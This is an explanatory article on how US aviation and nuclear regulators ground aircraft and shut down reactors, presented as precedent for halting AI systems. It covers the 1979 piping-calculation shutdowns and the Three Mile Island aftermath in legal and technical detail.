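# Aircraft groundings and nuclear shutdown orders as precedents for halting AI

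## What it means for a regulator to halt a licensed technology

A halt order is an official order to stop using a technology that has already been licensed or deployed. In civil aviation the usual form is a grounding, which keeps every aircraft of one type, or a defined part of the fleet, from flying. In nuclear power it is a shutdown order, which takes a reactor out of operation until the regulator agrees to a restart. Safety regulators have issued both repeatedly since 1979, sometimes after deaths and sometimes over a flaw that had hurt no one.

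These orders now matter outside aviation and nuclear power because governments have begun to halt AI systems, and several proposals from 2026 would give them standing powers to do so. As of December 2026, no country appears to license the developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) as it licenses airlines or reactor operators, so a government that wants to stop a model must rely on some other law. Aviation and nuclear regulators have had decades to work out who can stop a technology that people already rely on, what evidence they need, and how it can restart.

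### Refusing a licence and stopping what already runs

Halting a licensed technology, unlike refusing a licence, takes away a service that people already use. It affects airlines that have sold tickets, utilities that must buy power elsewhere, and investors who built relying on an earlier approval.

US law protects the holder of a licence more than an applicant. Under 5 U.S.C. § 558, part of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, an agency that wants to suspend or revoke a licence must first give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to show or achieve compliance. An applicant, who has no existing permission to defend, can expect proper proceedings and a decision within a reasonable time. The agency can skip the notice and the chance to comply if the holder acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety "requires otherwise". Emergency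 halts depend on that exception, or on a statute that sets the whole procedure aside.

Halting a reactor can be much faster than licensing one. Contested hearings on applications to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, often took years, according to *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), an agency release reprinted by Newsroom America. Under a rule it finalised in October 2026, the NRC aims to finish most of them in about a year. In March 1979, Harold Denton (1979), the agency's director of reactor regulation, gave a Virginia utility 48 hours to shut down a working reactor.

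Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, in title 42 of the U.S. Code, the NRC may revoke a nuclear plant's licence over any condition that would have justified refusing it in the first place. On paper, then, the standard is the same even after money has been spent on the plant and customers have been connected to it. If the NRC revokes a licence but "the public convenience and necessity" requires the plant to keep running, it may take possession of the plant and operate it, and must then pay just compensation.

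### How the FAA stops an aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Under section 44704 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, it does so when it finds that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets minimum standards. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate, and to get one it must conform to the type certificate and be in condition for safe operation. A single finding against a design can therefore affect every aircraft built to it.

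The FAA's usual tool is the airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, change or stop flying an aircraft type. Part 39 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Airworthiness Directives*, allows a directive when a product has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. An operator who ignores a directive commits a new violation with every flight. Owners may propose a different remedy if it gives an acceptable level of safety. They can usually get permission to fly the aircraft to a repair facility, though the FAA may refuse if it thinks the flight is unsafe.

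An airworthiness directive often begins with a report from the manufacturer, which must tell the FAA about failures, malfunctions and defects in its products. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, a Corrective Action Review Board inside the agency then assesses whether the condition is unsafe. Normally the FAA publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule. If the repair has to happen in less than 60 days, the agency can adopt the rule at once and take comments afterwards, according to the FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. In the most urgent cases, it sends an emergency directive straight to known owners and operators. Under the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives* guidance, this directive binds only the people who receive it until the FAA publishes it for everyone, normally within 30 days.

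An airworthiness directive grounds an aircraft when it forbids further flight until the owner has inspected or replaced a part. For many problems, the directive lets the aircraft keep flying while the owner does this work.

Section 44709 of title 49 of the U.S. Code gives the FAA a stronger power. After a reinspection or other investigation, the FAA may amend, suspend or revoke any part of a certificate if it decides that safety and the public interest require it. The notes to the section make clear that this covers type certificates, so the FAA can withdraw its approval of a design. It can also act against an airline's operating certificate. Before acting, the FAA must always tell the holder its reasons and, except in an emergency, must also give the holder a chance to answer them.

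Section 46105(c) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Regulations and orders*, gives the FAA its broadest emergency power. The Administrator need only be "of the opinion that an emergency exists" in air safety and that it requires immediate action. The Administrator may then issue orders immediately, with or without notice, and without following the Administrative Procedure Act. The main obligation is to begin a proceeding about the emergency at once. The FAA relied on this subsection when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, prohibiting flights rather than suspending the type certificate.

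### How the NRC stops a reactor

The NRC addresses each order to the holder of a particular reactor's licence, so a flaw common to several plants can require several orders. Denton signed a separate order for each of the two units at the Virginia station.

Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 2.202 Orders*, sets out the procedure. To modify, suspend or revoke a licence, the NRC must state either the violations it alleges or the "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts" it considers sufficient grounds, so it can act without an accident or a broken rule. The licensee must answer under oath, and may demand a hearing, within 20 days or another period set by the order. A licensee can also consent in writing, which waives its right to a hearing and to any later challenge to whatever it accepted.

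Some older halts were orders to show cause, which require a licensee to explain why the NRC should not change, suspend or revoke its licence. Such an order can also require an immediate shutdown, before the licensee has responded, as the 1979 orders did.

An NRC order becomes an emergency halt when it is immediately effective, meaning that it binds at once and any hearing comes afterwards. The NRC may make an order immediately effective if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that a violation was wilful. The licensee can then ask the presiding officer, who conducts the hearing, to lift the immediate effect on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" instead of adequate evidence. The licensee must produce evidence for this claim. The NRC's staff answer within five days and carry the burden of persuading the presiding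 officer that adequate evidence supports the order and that immediate effect is warranted.

"Adequate evidence" is a modest standard, and § 2.202 explains it mostly by listing what falls short of it. The rule also tends to keep the plant shut during the dispute, because the presiding officer may not suspend the order's immediate effect while the case is argued. Even if the licensee wins, the ruling has no force until the Commission, the agency's governing body, acts on it.

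The underlying safety standard comes from Section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act, which requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The NRC also calls this the absence of undue risk. The most useful account of the phrase "adequate protection" comes from a lawsuit over backfits, the changes that the NRC requires at plants it has already licensed. In 1985 the agency adopted a rule that a backfit's benefits had to justify its costs. The rule made exceptions for bringing a plant into compliance and for preventing undue risk, but the NRC intended to consider cost whenever it changed its view of what undue risk meant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued over the rule.

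In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Cir. 1987), Judge Abner Mikva struck down the rule and read the Act as setting two tiers of protection. The NRC must decide what adequate protection requires and impose it without regard to cost. Once a plant meets that level, the NRC may order further improvements and weigh their costs as strictly as it likes. The NRC rewrote the rule to remove its ambiguity, and the court upheld the new version, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

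The price of replacement power is therefore no legal excuse for running a plant that lacks adequate protection. But Mikva wrote that adequate protection "is not absolute protection", and accepted that the word "adequate" leaves the NRC some discretion. An agency reluctant to shut a plant could use that discretion to conclude that protection is still adequate, without mentioning money. The FAA's power over certificates has no express bar on considering cost, since section 44709 pairs safety with the public interest and does not mention cost.

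### Who can challenge a halt

The routes of appeal differ mainly in how soon somebody outside the regulator looks at the order.

| Order | Who may challenge it | Where | Does it bind in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA action on a certificate (section 44709) | Anyone the order adversely affects | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), then a federal court of appeals | No, unless the FAA declares an emergency |
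| FAA emergency order (section 46105(c)) | Anyone with a substantial interest in it | A federal court of appeals, normally within 60 days | Yes, unless the court grants a stay |
| Immediately effective NRC order (§ 2.202) | The licensee, or another person whom the order may adversely affect | A hearing within the NRC, then a federal court of appeals | Yes; the NRC's presiding officer cannot grant a stay |

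The NTSB is separate from the FAA and does not have to accept its findings of fact. It must decide an appeal within 60 days. Since 2000, a person affected by an emergency action on a certificate has also been able to ask the NTSB, within 48 hours, to review whether an emergency exists. The NTSB must rule within five days. If it finds no emergency, the order is on hold while the appeal proceeds. Before Congress added this step, the FAA's declaration of an emergency stood until the NTSB decided the whole case.

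Under the U.S. Code's § 46110, *Judicial review*, a party challenging an order issued under section 46105(c) petitions either the D.C. Circuit or the court of appeals for the place where it lives or has its main business. The court can suspend the order for good cause, but it must accept the FAA's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. The courts of appeals also have exclusive jurisdiction over final NRC orders, according to the Justice Department. A company may therefore lose months of business while its fleet or reactor sits idle, even if it eventually wins.

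### Observed failures and latent hazards

Regulators use these powers in two situations, after an observed failure or on the discovery of a latent hazard. An observed failure is a crash, accident or other harmful event that investigators can examine. The 737 MAX was grounded after two crashes, less than five months apart, that killed all 346 people on board. A latent hazard is a flaw or missing safety margin found by analysis, inspection or testing before it has caused harm. In the case of the Virginia reactor, one of five that the NRC ordered to shut or stay shut in March 1979, engineers had found an error in the calculations of how its pipes would withstand an earthquake, but no earthquake had damaged it.

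An observed failure is often more vivid evidence than a known flaw that has not yet caused harm, but no stronger. After a crash, a regulator knows that something went badly wrong but may not know what. The FAA's 2019 emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes*, cited "some similarities" between the two accidents and the possibility of a shared cause. In the reactor case, the NRC could identify the mistake exactly, but nobody could say when, or whether, an earthquake would test the pipes. Both agencies have the power to act before harm occurs.

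### Comparing the cases

Such different halts can be compared on four measures: speed, evidence, political pressure and industry response. Speed should be measured over two intervals, from the day the regulator learned of the problem to the day of the order, and from the order to the actual stop. Measuring only the second would make a regulator look fast even if it had known about a defect for years.

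Evidence means what officials knew when they decided, since later investigations can make a guess look like knowledge or a reasonable precaution look foolish. Political pressure can come from legislators, foreign regulators and frightened passengers who want a halt, or from companies and customers who want to carry on. It is the hardest of the four to document because much of it leaves no public record. Industry response covers what companies did before and after the order, including whether they reported the flaw, stopped voluntarily, complied, went to court or lobbied for a quicker return.

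A fifth measure is the restart conditions, meaning what somebody must do and show before the technology may run again. Denton named them on the first day: redo the earthquake analysis without the error, and fix whatever failed to meet the engineering code. The FAA listed no such technical conditions when it grounded the 737 MAX. The grounding was to last until the Administrator decided that the emergency no longer required it.

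## Five reactors shut over a calculation error, March 1979

On 13 March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors in the eastern United States to shut down or stay shut, because engineers had designed their pipes with a computer program that combined earthquake loads wrongly. Critics have since argued that the hazard was too small to justify the cost.

### How the loads cancelled out

The pipes that keep a reactor safe must survive the design basis earthquake, the strongest earthquake the plant has to be designed for. Stone and Webster, the engineering firm for all five plants, calculated the forces on many of these pipes with a program called PIPESTRESS. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979), traced the error to SHOCK 2, one of the program's subroutines.

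An earthquake shakes the ground sideways and up and down at the same time. SHOCK 2 first calculated how each motion would load a pipe on its own. It then had to combine the results, because sideways shaking can also push parts of a pipe up or down, so two motions may load the same point along the same axis. The program added the loads with their plus and minus signs, a method known as algebraic summation.

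Suppose that horizontal shaking produces a peak vertical load of +10 units at one point on a pipe, and vertical shaking produces a peak of −8 at the same point. There are three ways to combine them:

| Method | Calculation | Combined load |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic sum (SHOCK 2) | 10 − 8 | 2 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | √(10² + 8²) = √164 | 12.8 |
| Absolute sum | 10 + 8 | 18 |

The algebraic sum is wrong here because each number is a peak, and the program did not calculate when each peak would occur. A shaking pipe swings back and forth, so a load that pushes down at one moment may push up at the next and add to the other load. The absolute sum covers the worst case, in which both peaks occur at the same time and push the same way. The square root method accounts for the fact that the peaks probably do not coincide. Engineers may keep the signs only in a time-history analysis,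 a much more complex method that follows the loads from moment to moment.

In this example, a support designed for 2 units might have to carry 12.8, more than six times as much. The error could also make the calculated load too large. If both loads had been positive, SHOCK 2 would have given 18 instead of the square root method's 12.8. Engineers therefore had to recalculate the pipes to find out which ones had a problem.

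Algebraic summation was accepted practice in part of the industry when these plants were designed, according to the NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart*. The agency issued guidance on combining earthquake loads in December 1974, but did not check at the time whether older plants had used unacceptable methods. Before the shutdowns, the Reactor Safety Study, a large government assessment of accident risk, had also examined the earthquake design of the Surry plant in Virginia, which it used as a model. Its reviewers noticed that the method of combining loads was incorrect, but they thought the program used absolute values and concluded that the results erred on the safe side.

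If engineers underestimate the load on a pipe, they may make the pipe, or more often its supports and welds, too weak. Some of the affected pipes carried the water that cools the reactor core, and others belonged to the emergency systems that replace this water if it escapes. A single earthquake could therefore break a cooling pipe and disable the emergency system, and the core could then overheat and melt.

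### From a heavy valve to a shutdown order

The error was found because some valves at Beaver Valley 1, in Pennsylvania, were heavier than the manufacturer's drawings showed. Stone and Webster rechecked the emergency cooling pipes using the correct weight. On 26 October 1978 the plant's operator, Duquesne Light, reported to the NRC that some of this piping could be overstressed. Two weeks later it said the report was mistaken. On 6 December the company filed another report, noting that PIPESTRESS and a newer program, NUPIPE, summed forces differently. It concluded that the older method was acceptable for Beaver Valley and that only one pipe's supports needed work.

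An NRC inspector kept pursuing the discrepancy, telephoning the site repeatedly and reviewing the engineers' detailed report. By 22 December the inspector and headquarters staff agreed there might be a problem. The matter then moved slowly between two NRC offices. The inspector's regional office sent a memo about it in January, but in early February the staff found that nobody had formally transferred responsibility for it.

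On 1 March the NRC asked to see a computer run. Stone and Webster did not normally hand over such proprietary data, so it agreed to bring a run to a meeting on 8 March. The NRC's engineers arrived believing that both programs were sound and that somebody had probably made an input error. At the meeting they learned how SHOCK 2 added the loads.

On 9 March Duquesne Light took Beaver Valley off power for the weekend, and the NRC sent staff to Stone and Webster's offices in Boston. The firm dedicated its computer to the recalculation. By 12 March the NRC had confirmed that stresses in some Beaver Valley pipes, and not only in their supports, exceeded the permitted limits. Harold Denton issued the shutdown orders the next day, with the Commission's agreement. The plants had 48 hours to reach cold shutdown, and their owners expected all of them to do so by the night of 15 March.

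| Reactor | Situation on 13 March | Order lifted or relaxed | Net cost of replacement power per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee, Maine | 48 hours to shut down | 24 May 1979 | $450,000 |
| Beaver Valley 1, Pennsylvania | Off power since 9 March | August 1979 | $160,000 |
| FitzPatrick, New York | 48 hours to shut down | 14 August 1979 | $330,000 |
| Surry 1, Virginia | 48 hours to shut down | 22 August 1979 | $340,000 |
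| Surry 2, Virginia | Already shut for steam generator repairs | Still shut for repairs in October 1979 | Not estimated |

The NRC took five days to act once it understood the error, but 138 days from Duquesne Light's first report. In a letter from the NRC (1979) to Representative John Dingell, chairman Joseph Hendrie wrote that the agency was "troubled by the length of time" it took to discover and correct the error. The NRC opened an inspection into whether Stone and Webster had broken the rules on reporting defects. The NRC's own handling in January and February also accounts for several weeks of the delay. The agency later admitted to Hart that it had not kept all five commissioners properly informed during the final rush.

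### Why the NRC would not let the plants run

Reactor safety depends on defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that a single failure does not lead to disaster. Denton argued in his orders that the error might be widespread enough to undermine these safeguards, because one earthquake could damage several systems at once. Replying to a telegram that a Maine businessman had sent President Carter about the shutdowns, he wrote that an earthquake "of not extremely low likelihood" could both cause an accident and stop the safety systems from working. The Three Mile Island accident happened two weeks after the orders, and Hart asked why some reactors of the same type had been allowed to keep running. The NRC answered that a repeat of that accident would take several failures in a particular sequence, while a single earthquake could be enough to cause an accident at the five plants.

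On 27 March Denton told Congress that the chance of an earthquake stronger than the design basis was between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year at each site. The NRC later gave Hart wider ranges. Based on peak ground acceleration, it estimated that shaking at the design level might recur every 1,000 to 10,000 years at Beaver Valley and every 250 to 3,500 years at Maine Yankee. Another measure gave a range of 50 to 700 years for Maine Yankee. The agency warned that such estimates could differ by more than a factor of ten depending on the assumptions, and that they covered ground shaking, not pipe failure.

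A magnitude 4.0 earthquake occurred about 10 kilometres from Maine Yankee on 17 April, while the plant was shut. It caused no damage and was too weak at the site to trigger the plant's motion recorder.

Witnesses for Stone and Webster told congressional committees that the NRC could have made the plants safer without shutting them. They suggested lower power, an earthquake watch and extra staff. Hendrie rejected all three in his letter to Dingell. He wrote that lower power would not reduce the stress on the pipes, because their temperature and pressure would stay the same. Nobody could forecast earthquakes accurately, and even a successful warning would do little to help the plant withstand one. Extra staff might help after an earthquake but could not make the pipes stronger.

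### What the recalculation found

Maine Yankee restarted first because it had the least to recalculate. The NRC had initially thought that the faulty method affected much of the plant's piping, but only 19 of the 39 affected computer analyses covered safety-related pipes. On 2 April the owner reported that it had redone the analyses and that no modifications were necessary. The pipes met the original earthquake standard, but the owner later stiffened two supports in the system that sprays water inside the containment building. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, this was to allow for flexing in the supports' base plates.

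The NRC took another seven weeks to approve the restart. It had Brookhaven National Laboratory solve a sample problem independently, and the results agreed to within about 10 per cent. In May the owner found that early versions of another program might have miscalculated how the pipes vibrate. Sample checks showed acceptable stresses, so the NRC let the plant run on condition that the owner recheck the remaining pipes within 60 days of restart.

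Nobody requested a hearing on the order, according to the NRC's *Termination of Order to Show Cause*, but there was local opposition to the restart. The Maine Historical Society's *Press conference with Gov. Joseph Brennan, May 25, 1979* (1979) records many protests and the governor's statement that he would not use his emergency powers to close Maine Yankee. The NRC also received a request to keep the plant shut over other matters, including its evacuation plan. It replied that once the owner had resolved the issues in the order, the plant could restart unless another safety concern justified a shutdown.

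The other plants took much longer than the NRC expected. *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions* (Kenneke, 1979), an internal memo from the acting head of the agency's policy evaluation office, estimated that they might restart in May or early June if all went well. Kenneke noted that when a calculation showed too much stress, the owners preferred doing a more detailed calculation to changing the hardware, apparently because they feared that a modification would require a hearing and prolong the shutdown. At Beaver Valley and Surry, the more detailed methods accounted for how the soil under a building absorbs shaking, which could lower the calculated load on the pipes.

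The strongest evidence that the error mattered came from Beaver Valley. The NRC told Hart that six pipe supports there needed modification, at least one pipe connection needed reinforcement, and the owner had to add three shock-absorbing restraints. About 95 per cent of the calculated stresses and loads would have stayed within the limits in the design basis earthquake. The rest might have exceeded them in an earthquake with less than half the ground acceleration. The NRC expected an earthquake of that strength roughly once in hundreds of years or more.

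The results elsewhere were milder. The NRC reported that the owner of another of the plants reanalysed 96 piping problems and had to change hardware for five, only one because of excessive earthquake stress. The other changes came from heat stresses, differences in modelling, and differences between the drawings and what builders had installed. FitzPatrick's owner had 989 supports to review. Paul Early reported on the owner's behalf that 37 still needed modification but that all of them could do their job.

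The reanalysis therefore showed that most of the pipes were adequate but that some parts, mainly supports, did not meet the engineering code. It did not show that any pipe would have broken, because a part that exceeds a code limit has lost some safety margin but may still be far from failing. The NRC did not calculate how strong an earthquake it would have taken to break the original pipes.

### Checking the other plants

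On 14 April the NRC extended the inquiry to every US power reactor with an operating licence or construction permit. In Bulletin 79-07, *Seismic Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979), it told owners to find out whether anyone had used algebraic summation for their safety-related pipes, and to show that they had checked their programs against known solutions or other programs. An owner who found the method had to submit a plan for re-evaluating the pipes and estimate how much less able the plant was to survive an earthquake in the meantime. Operating plants had 10 days to reply, and plants under construction had 45.

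By October the NRC had identified 25 licensed reactors where engineers had used the method, including the original five. It did not order the other 20 to shut down. In most of them the error affected only a few systems, and the NRC let them operate while their owners did the analysis. It was more cautious where engineers had used the method extensively. The owner of the two Brunswick reactors in North Carolina shut them voluntarily, and Indian Point 3 in New York, which was down for refuelling, had to finish the work before it restarted.

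### The dispute over cost

On the day of the orders, Denton told reporters that the shutdowns could cause local power shortages and would probably raise electricity bills. *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (Fort Myers News-Press, 1979) also reported his view that the agency was not allowed to consider the economic effects. Oil was already scarce after the Iranian revolution, and three of the plants' owners were together burning about 75,000 barrels a day to replace the lost output. Kenneke's figures made power shortages look less likely. They put spare capacity that summer at about 2,900 megawatts in New England without Maine Yankee and about 6,600 in New York without FitzPatrick, before allowing for unexpected breakdowns.

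FitzPatrick's owner asked the NRC to rescind its order immediately. It argued that the region was seismically inactive, that similar reactors in Japan had performed well in earthquakes, and that continued operation posed no undue risk. Denton himself had described to Congress the many safety margins in a reactor's earthquake design, and had said the criteria for hospitals and schools were 8 to 20 times less conservative.

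Jack Devanney, a later critic, calls the orders grossly disproportionate. He argues that any sensible comparison of costs and benefits would have favored keeping the plants running and strengthening the supports at the next planned outage. He estimates that the shutdowns cost $350 million or more, assuming that the country needed an extra 180,000 barrels of oil a day for three months. That estimate looks too high, because one of the five reactors was already out of service for repairs and Beaver Valley's owner was replacing its power mainly with coal. Multiplying the utilities' daily cost figures by the length of each shutdown gives about $160 million, although rising oil prices during 1979 may have pushed the true cost higher.

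The NRC replied that it could not trade safety for cheaper power. Its lawyers advised in March 1979 that it had no authority to weigh broad economic effects such as oil imports, and the D.C. Circuit read the Act in much the same way eight years later. But the lawyers admitted that the law was "by no means clear", and the law gave the agency more discretion than Denton had suggested. According to Kenneke's memo, the Commission could have let the plants run through periods of peak demand and postponed the repairs if it first found that this created no undue risk.

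In mid-March the NRC had little basis for such a finding. It had seen excessive stresses at Beaver Valley and knew that Stone and Webster had used the same subroutine at the other four reactors. The case for an immediate halt was strongest at Beaver Valley. At Maine Yankee it rested on an inference that turned out to be wrong, and the plant stayed shut for ten weeks. But the risk was not trivial by the NRC's own figures. The NRC told Hart that the newly discovered earthquake deficiencies raised the estimated chance of a core melt to three or four times the Reactor Safety Study's figure.

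Comparing the risk of running the plants with the cost of keeping them shut might have settled the argument. Kenneke told the commissioners in April that neither the NRC nor the owners were doing this, partly because it was so hard to predict what a severe earthquake would do.

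## Reactor shutdowns and the licensing pause after Three Mile Island, 1979–1985

After the accident at Three Mile Island 2, in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, the NRC had most other reactors of the same make shut down for several weeks. It issued no new operating licences for eleven months, and it kept the undamaged reactor next door shut for more than six years. Much of the difference in length came from what the NRC required before each halt could end.

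### A weakness shared by nine reactors

The accident began when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. A steam generator cools the reactor by using its heat to boil water, so it needs a steady supply. Backup pumps started, but no water got through for eight minutes because somebody had left their valves closed. Pressure in the reactor rose and opened a relief valve, which then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

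Babcock and Wilcox had supplied the damaged reactor and eight others then licensed in the United States. The NRC's *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979), a bulletin issued on 1 April, warned that parts of the accident seemed to apply to the company's other reactors. NRC staff later concluded that the design was unusually sensitive to trouble in the feedwater supply. Its steam generators held relatively little water and could boil dry within minutes. A loss of feedwater did not directly shut down the reactor, which kept running until rising pressure triggered a shutdown. The relief valve opened at a lower pressure, so routine feedwater faults repeatedly opened a valve that could stick open.

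A failure similar to the one at Three Mile Island had occurred in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a Babcock and Wilcox reactor in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and someone noticed the open valve in time. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, and he urged the company to send its customers new instructions. The company had not done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened 13 months later.

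### Shutting the sister reactors

Despite its suspicion, the NRC did not immediately order a halt. In mid-April its spokesman Frank Ingram said the agency was not considering shutting any plants, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Sees Need For*. It was then sending owners safety bulletins and thinking of extending them to all 43 pressurised water reactors, the broad class that included Three Mile Island.

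The commissioners then met repeatedly in the week of 23 April, and by the end of the week the utilities had agreed to shut their plants and make changes. On 7 May the Commission voted 5–0 for orders covering Rancho Seco, in California, and the three Oconee reactors, in South Carolina. According to *Affirmation Session 79-11* (1979), by the agency's secretary, Chilk, these orders confirmed agreements the staff had already reached with the owners. Similar orders for the other three plants followed within two weeks. The utilities had offered the shutdowns voluntarily, but the orders made them binding, so an owner could not simply change its mind and restart.

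Before restarting, an owner had to:

- make the backup feedwater supply faster and more reliable, and give operators a way to control it independently of the plant's automatic control system;
- install a device to shut down the reactor as soon as the main feedwater or the turbine failed;
- analyse small leaks of cooling water and write instructions for handling them;
- have a senior operator in the control room who had practised the Three Mile Island accident on a simulator.

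The NRC had also told owners to change the pressure settings so that the reactor would shut down before the relief valve opened. Larger improvements could wait until the plants were running again.

These were short lists of finite tasks, and the owners finished them quickly. The NRC cleared the Oconee reactors in May, Arkansas Nuclear One 1 around the end of that month, Rancho Seco in late June, and Davis-Besse and Florida's Crystal River 3 in early July. The five reactors that the NRC had shut in March over pipe calculations took longer on average, although nothing had gone wrong at any of them.

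The Commission let its staff decide when the work was good enough. One commissioner, Peter Bradford, voted for the 7 May orders but would have preferred that they require another Commission order before any restart. Leaving the decision to the staff saved time, and it meant that the officials who had negotiated the changes also judged whether the owners had made them.

The order let Duke Power keep Oconee 1 and 2 running for the time being, although the other sister reactors had shut at once. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had asked the Commission on 25 April to shut every Babcock and Wilcox plant until investigators understood the accident, petitioned for an immediate shutdown. It believed the commissioners had spared the two units because they feared a power shortage, and it submitted an analysis in which Vince Taylor found that the region had more than enough spare capacity.

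The NRC refused the petition on 18 May. It replied that public safety had not required all three units to shut immediately, and that it had reached this judgment without considering the power supply. Commissioner Bradford disagreed. He thought the petition was practically moot by then, but said that power supply had been relevant, at least to his own view of when the units should shut. The order itself did not rely on power supply, and the agency's lawyers had advised two months earlier that the agency could not weigh broad economic effects.

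### A pause without a moratorium

The NRC also stopped licensing new reactors because its staff was busy with the accident. Neither Congress nor any single NRC decision imposed this pause. It delayed reactors that utilities had finished or nearly finished building, but it was not a halt order, since it did not apply to plants that already had operating licences.

The agency made the arrangement more formal in October 1979 by publishing an interim policy under which it would issue a new construction permit or operating licence only after the commissioners themselves had acted. On 2 November they voted 4–0 to suspend the rule that let a licence follow directly from a decision by one of the agency's hearing boards (Chilk, *Affirmation Session 79-36*, 1979). The suspension had no end date and did not apply to enforcement cases or amendments to existing licences.

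For much of 1979, Congress debated a narrower halt that would cover only permits to build reactors. In May the House Interior Committee approved a six-month moratorium 23 to 7, over the opposition of its chairman, Morris Udall. The House Speaker, Thomas O'Neill, said he would be "very surprised if it didn't pass", according to *U. S. moves towards bar on N-plants*, a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. The Senate had a similar proposal from Gary Hart and Edward Kennedy before it by July, and rejected it 57 to 35. The House voted down Edward Markey's version 254 to 135 on 29 November, a month after the official investigation released its report.

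The Carter administration opposed both amendments. The League of Conservation Voters supported the moratorium, but its *1979 Scorecard Vote* (1979) called Markey's amendment partly symbolic. The amendment would have affected at most six to eight plants, and the NRC was not issuing permits anyway. Opponents could therefore vote against a moratorium without ending the pause.

President Carter appointed a 12-member commission, chaired by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, to conduct the official investigation. It severely criticised the industry and its regulator, the NRC, and proposed replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Its members split over a moratorium, but The Harvard Crimson's *Key Legislators Criticize Nuclear Panels Findings* (1979) reported a poll in which a majority of Americans favoured stopping construction until the public's safety could be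 assured.

The commission's members disagreed more about the terms of a moratorium than about whether to have one. In *Supplemental Views*, Kemeny (1979) wrote that eight members had voted for at least one of three versions, but that the group could not agree on the criteria. The version they discussed longest would have withheld construction permits until the investigations were complete and the President and Congress had had time to consider them. Six members voted for it, four voted against and two abstained, leaving it one vote short of the seven it needed. It would not have required any change to the reactors before permits resumed.

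The Kemeny Commission did agree on conditions for individual licences. It recommended that, before granting a licence, the NRC consider which new safety improvements the plant needed, review whether the company was competent to run it, and require approved state and local emergency plans. In December Carter declined to abolish the NRC and urged it to finish its reforms and resume licensing within six months.

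The NRC ended the pause in stages. On 29 February 1980 it allowed the Tennessee Valley Authority to load fuel at Sequoyah 1 and test the reactor at up to 5 per cent of full power. Low-power licences like this one let owners test equipment and train operators while the NRC finished writing its new requirements. They carried much less risk than full-power ones because a reactor at 5 per cent power builds up far less of the heat that can melt a core. North Anna 2, in Virginia, and Salem 2, in New Jersey, received low-power licences in April. North Anna 2 received the first full-power licence in August, nearly 17 months after the accident.

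By then the agency had turned the lessons of the accident into a long list of requirements. Control rooms needed instruments that showed whether a relief valve was actually open and how close the cooling water was to boiling. Each shift needed an adviser with engineering training. New rules required emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of a plant. Utilities that already had operating licences had to make many of the same changes, but most could do so without a long shutdown. The industry had also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979.

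### The undamaged reactor

Three Mile Island 1 stood beside the wrecked unit and had the same design. It was returning to service after refuelling when the accident happened, and its owner, Metropolitan Edison, kept it shut. On 2 July 1979, after clearing most of the other reactors of that design, the NRC ordered the company, with immediate effect, to keep it shut until further notice.

On 9 August the Commission set out what a restart would require. Metropolitan Edison had to make the same technical changes as the other owners. It also had to show that the two units were properly separated, that cleaning up Unit 2 would not endanger Unit 1, that its emergency plans and procedures were adequate, and that its managers had the ability and resources to run a reactor safely. A licensing board would hold a public hearing on these requirements, and the Commission would make the final decision.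 At Rancho Seco, by contrast, the reactor was already back in service when a hearing board examined the NRC's order in 1980.

The Commission had good reason to ask about management. Poor training and instructions had led the operators to make the errors that turned a stuck valve into a melted core, and a better valve indicator would not have fixed the training or the instructions. But the Commission could not check competence against a fixed limit, as it could a recalculated pipe stress. In March 1980 it tried to be more specific by giving the board a list of management questions about staffing, training, maintenance, the company's finances and other matters. Each question gave the plant's opponents something more to contest.

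The hearings opened in October 1980. In August 1981 the board found the management fit to run the plant, but it left open the matter of operators at Unit 1 who had just been caught cheating in the NRC's licensing examinations. The board reopened the hearing and appointed Gary Milhollin, a law professor, to take evidence. Milhollin judged the company more harshly than the board did. In July 1982 the board again supported a restart, with conditions on training and testing.

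In November 1981 workers found that sulphur contamination had corroded thousands of tubes in the plant's steam generators while the reactor stood idle. Repairs and testing continued into 1983. The corrosion was unrelated to the accident and probably would not have taken the same form if the plant had been running.

### The claim of psychological harm

People Against Nuclear Energy, a group of local residents, told the NRC that restarting Unit 1 would cause severe anxiety among people who had lived through the accident and would damage the surrounding communities. The group said these counted as environmental effects, which the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study when they make major decisions. The commissioners split 2–2, which kept the issue out of the hearing.

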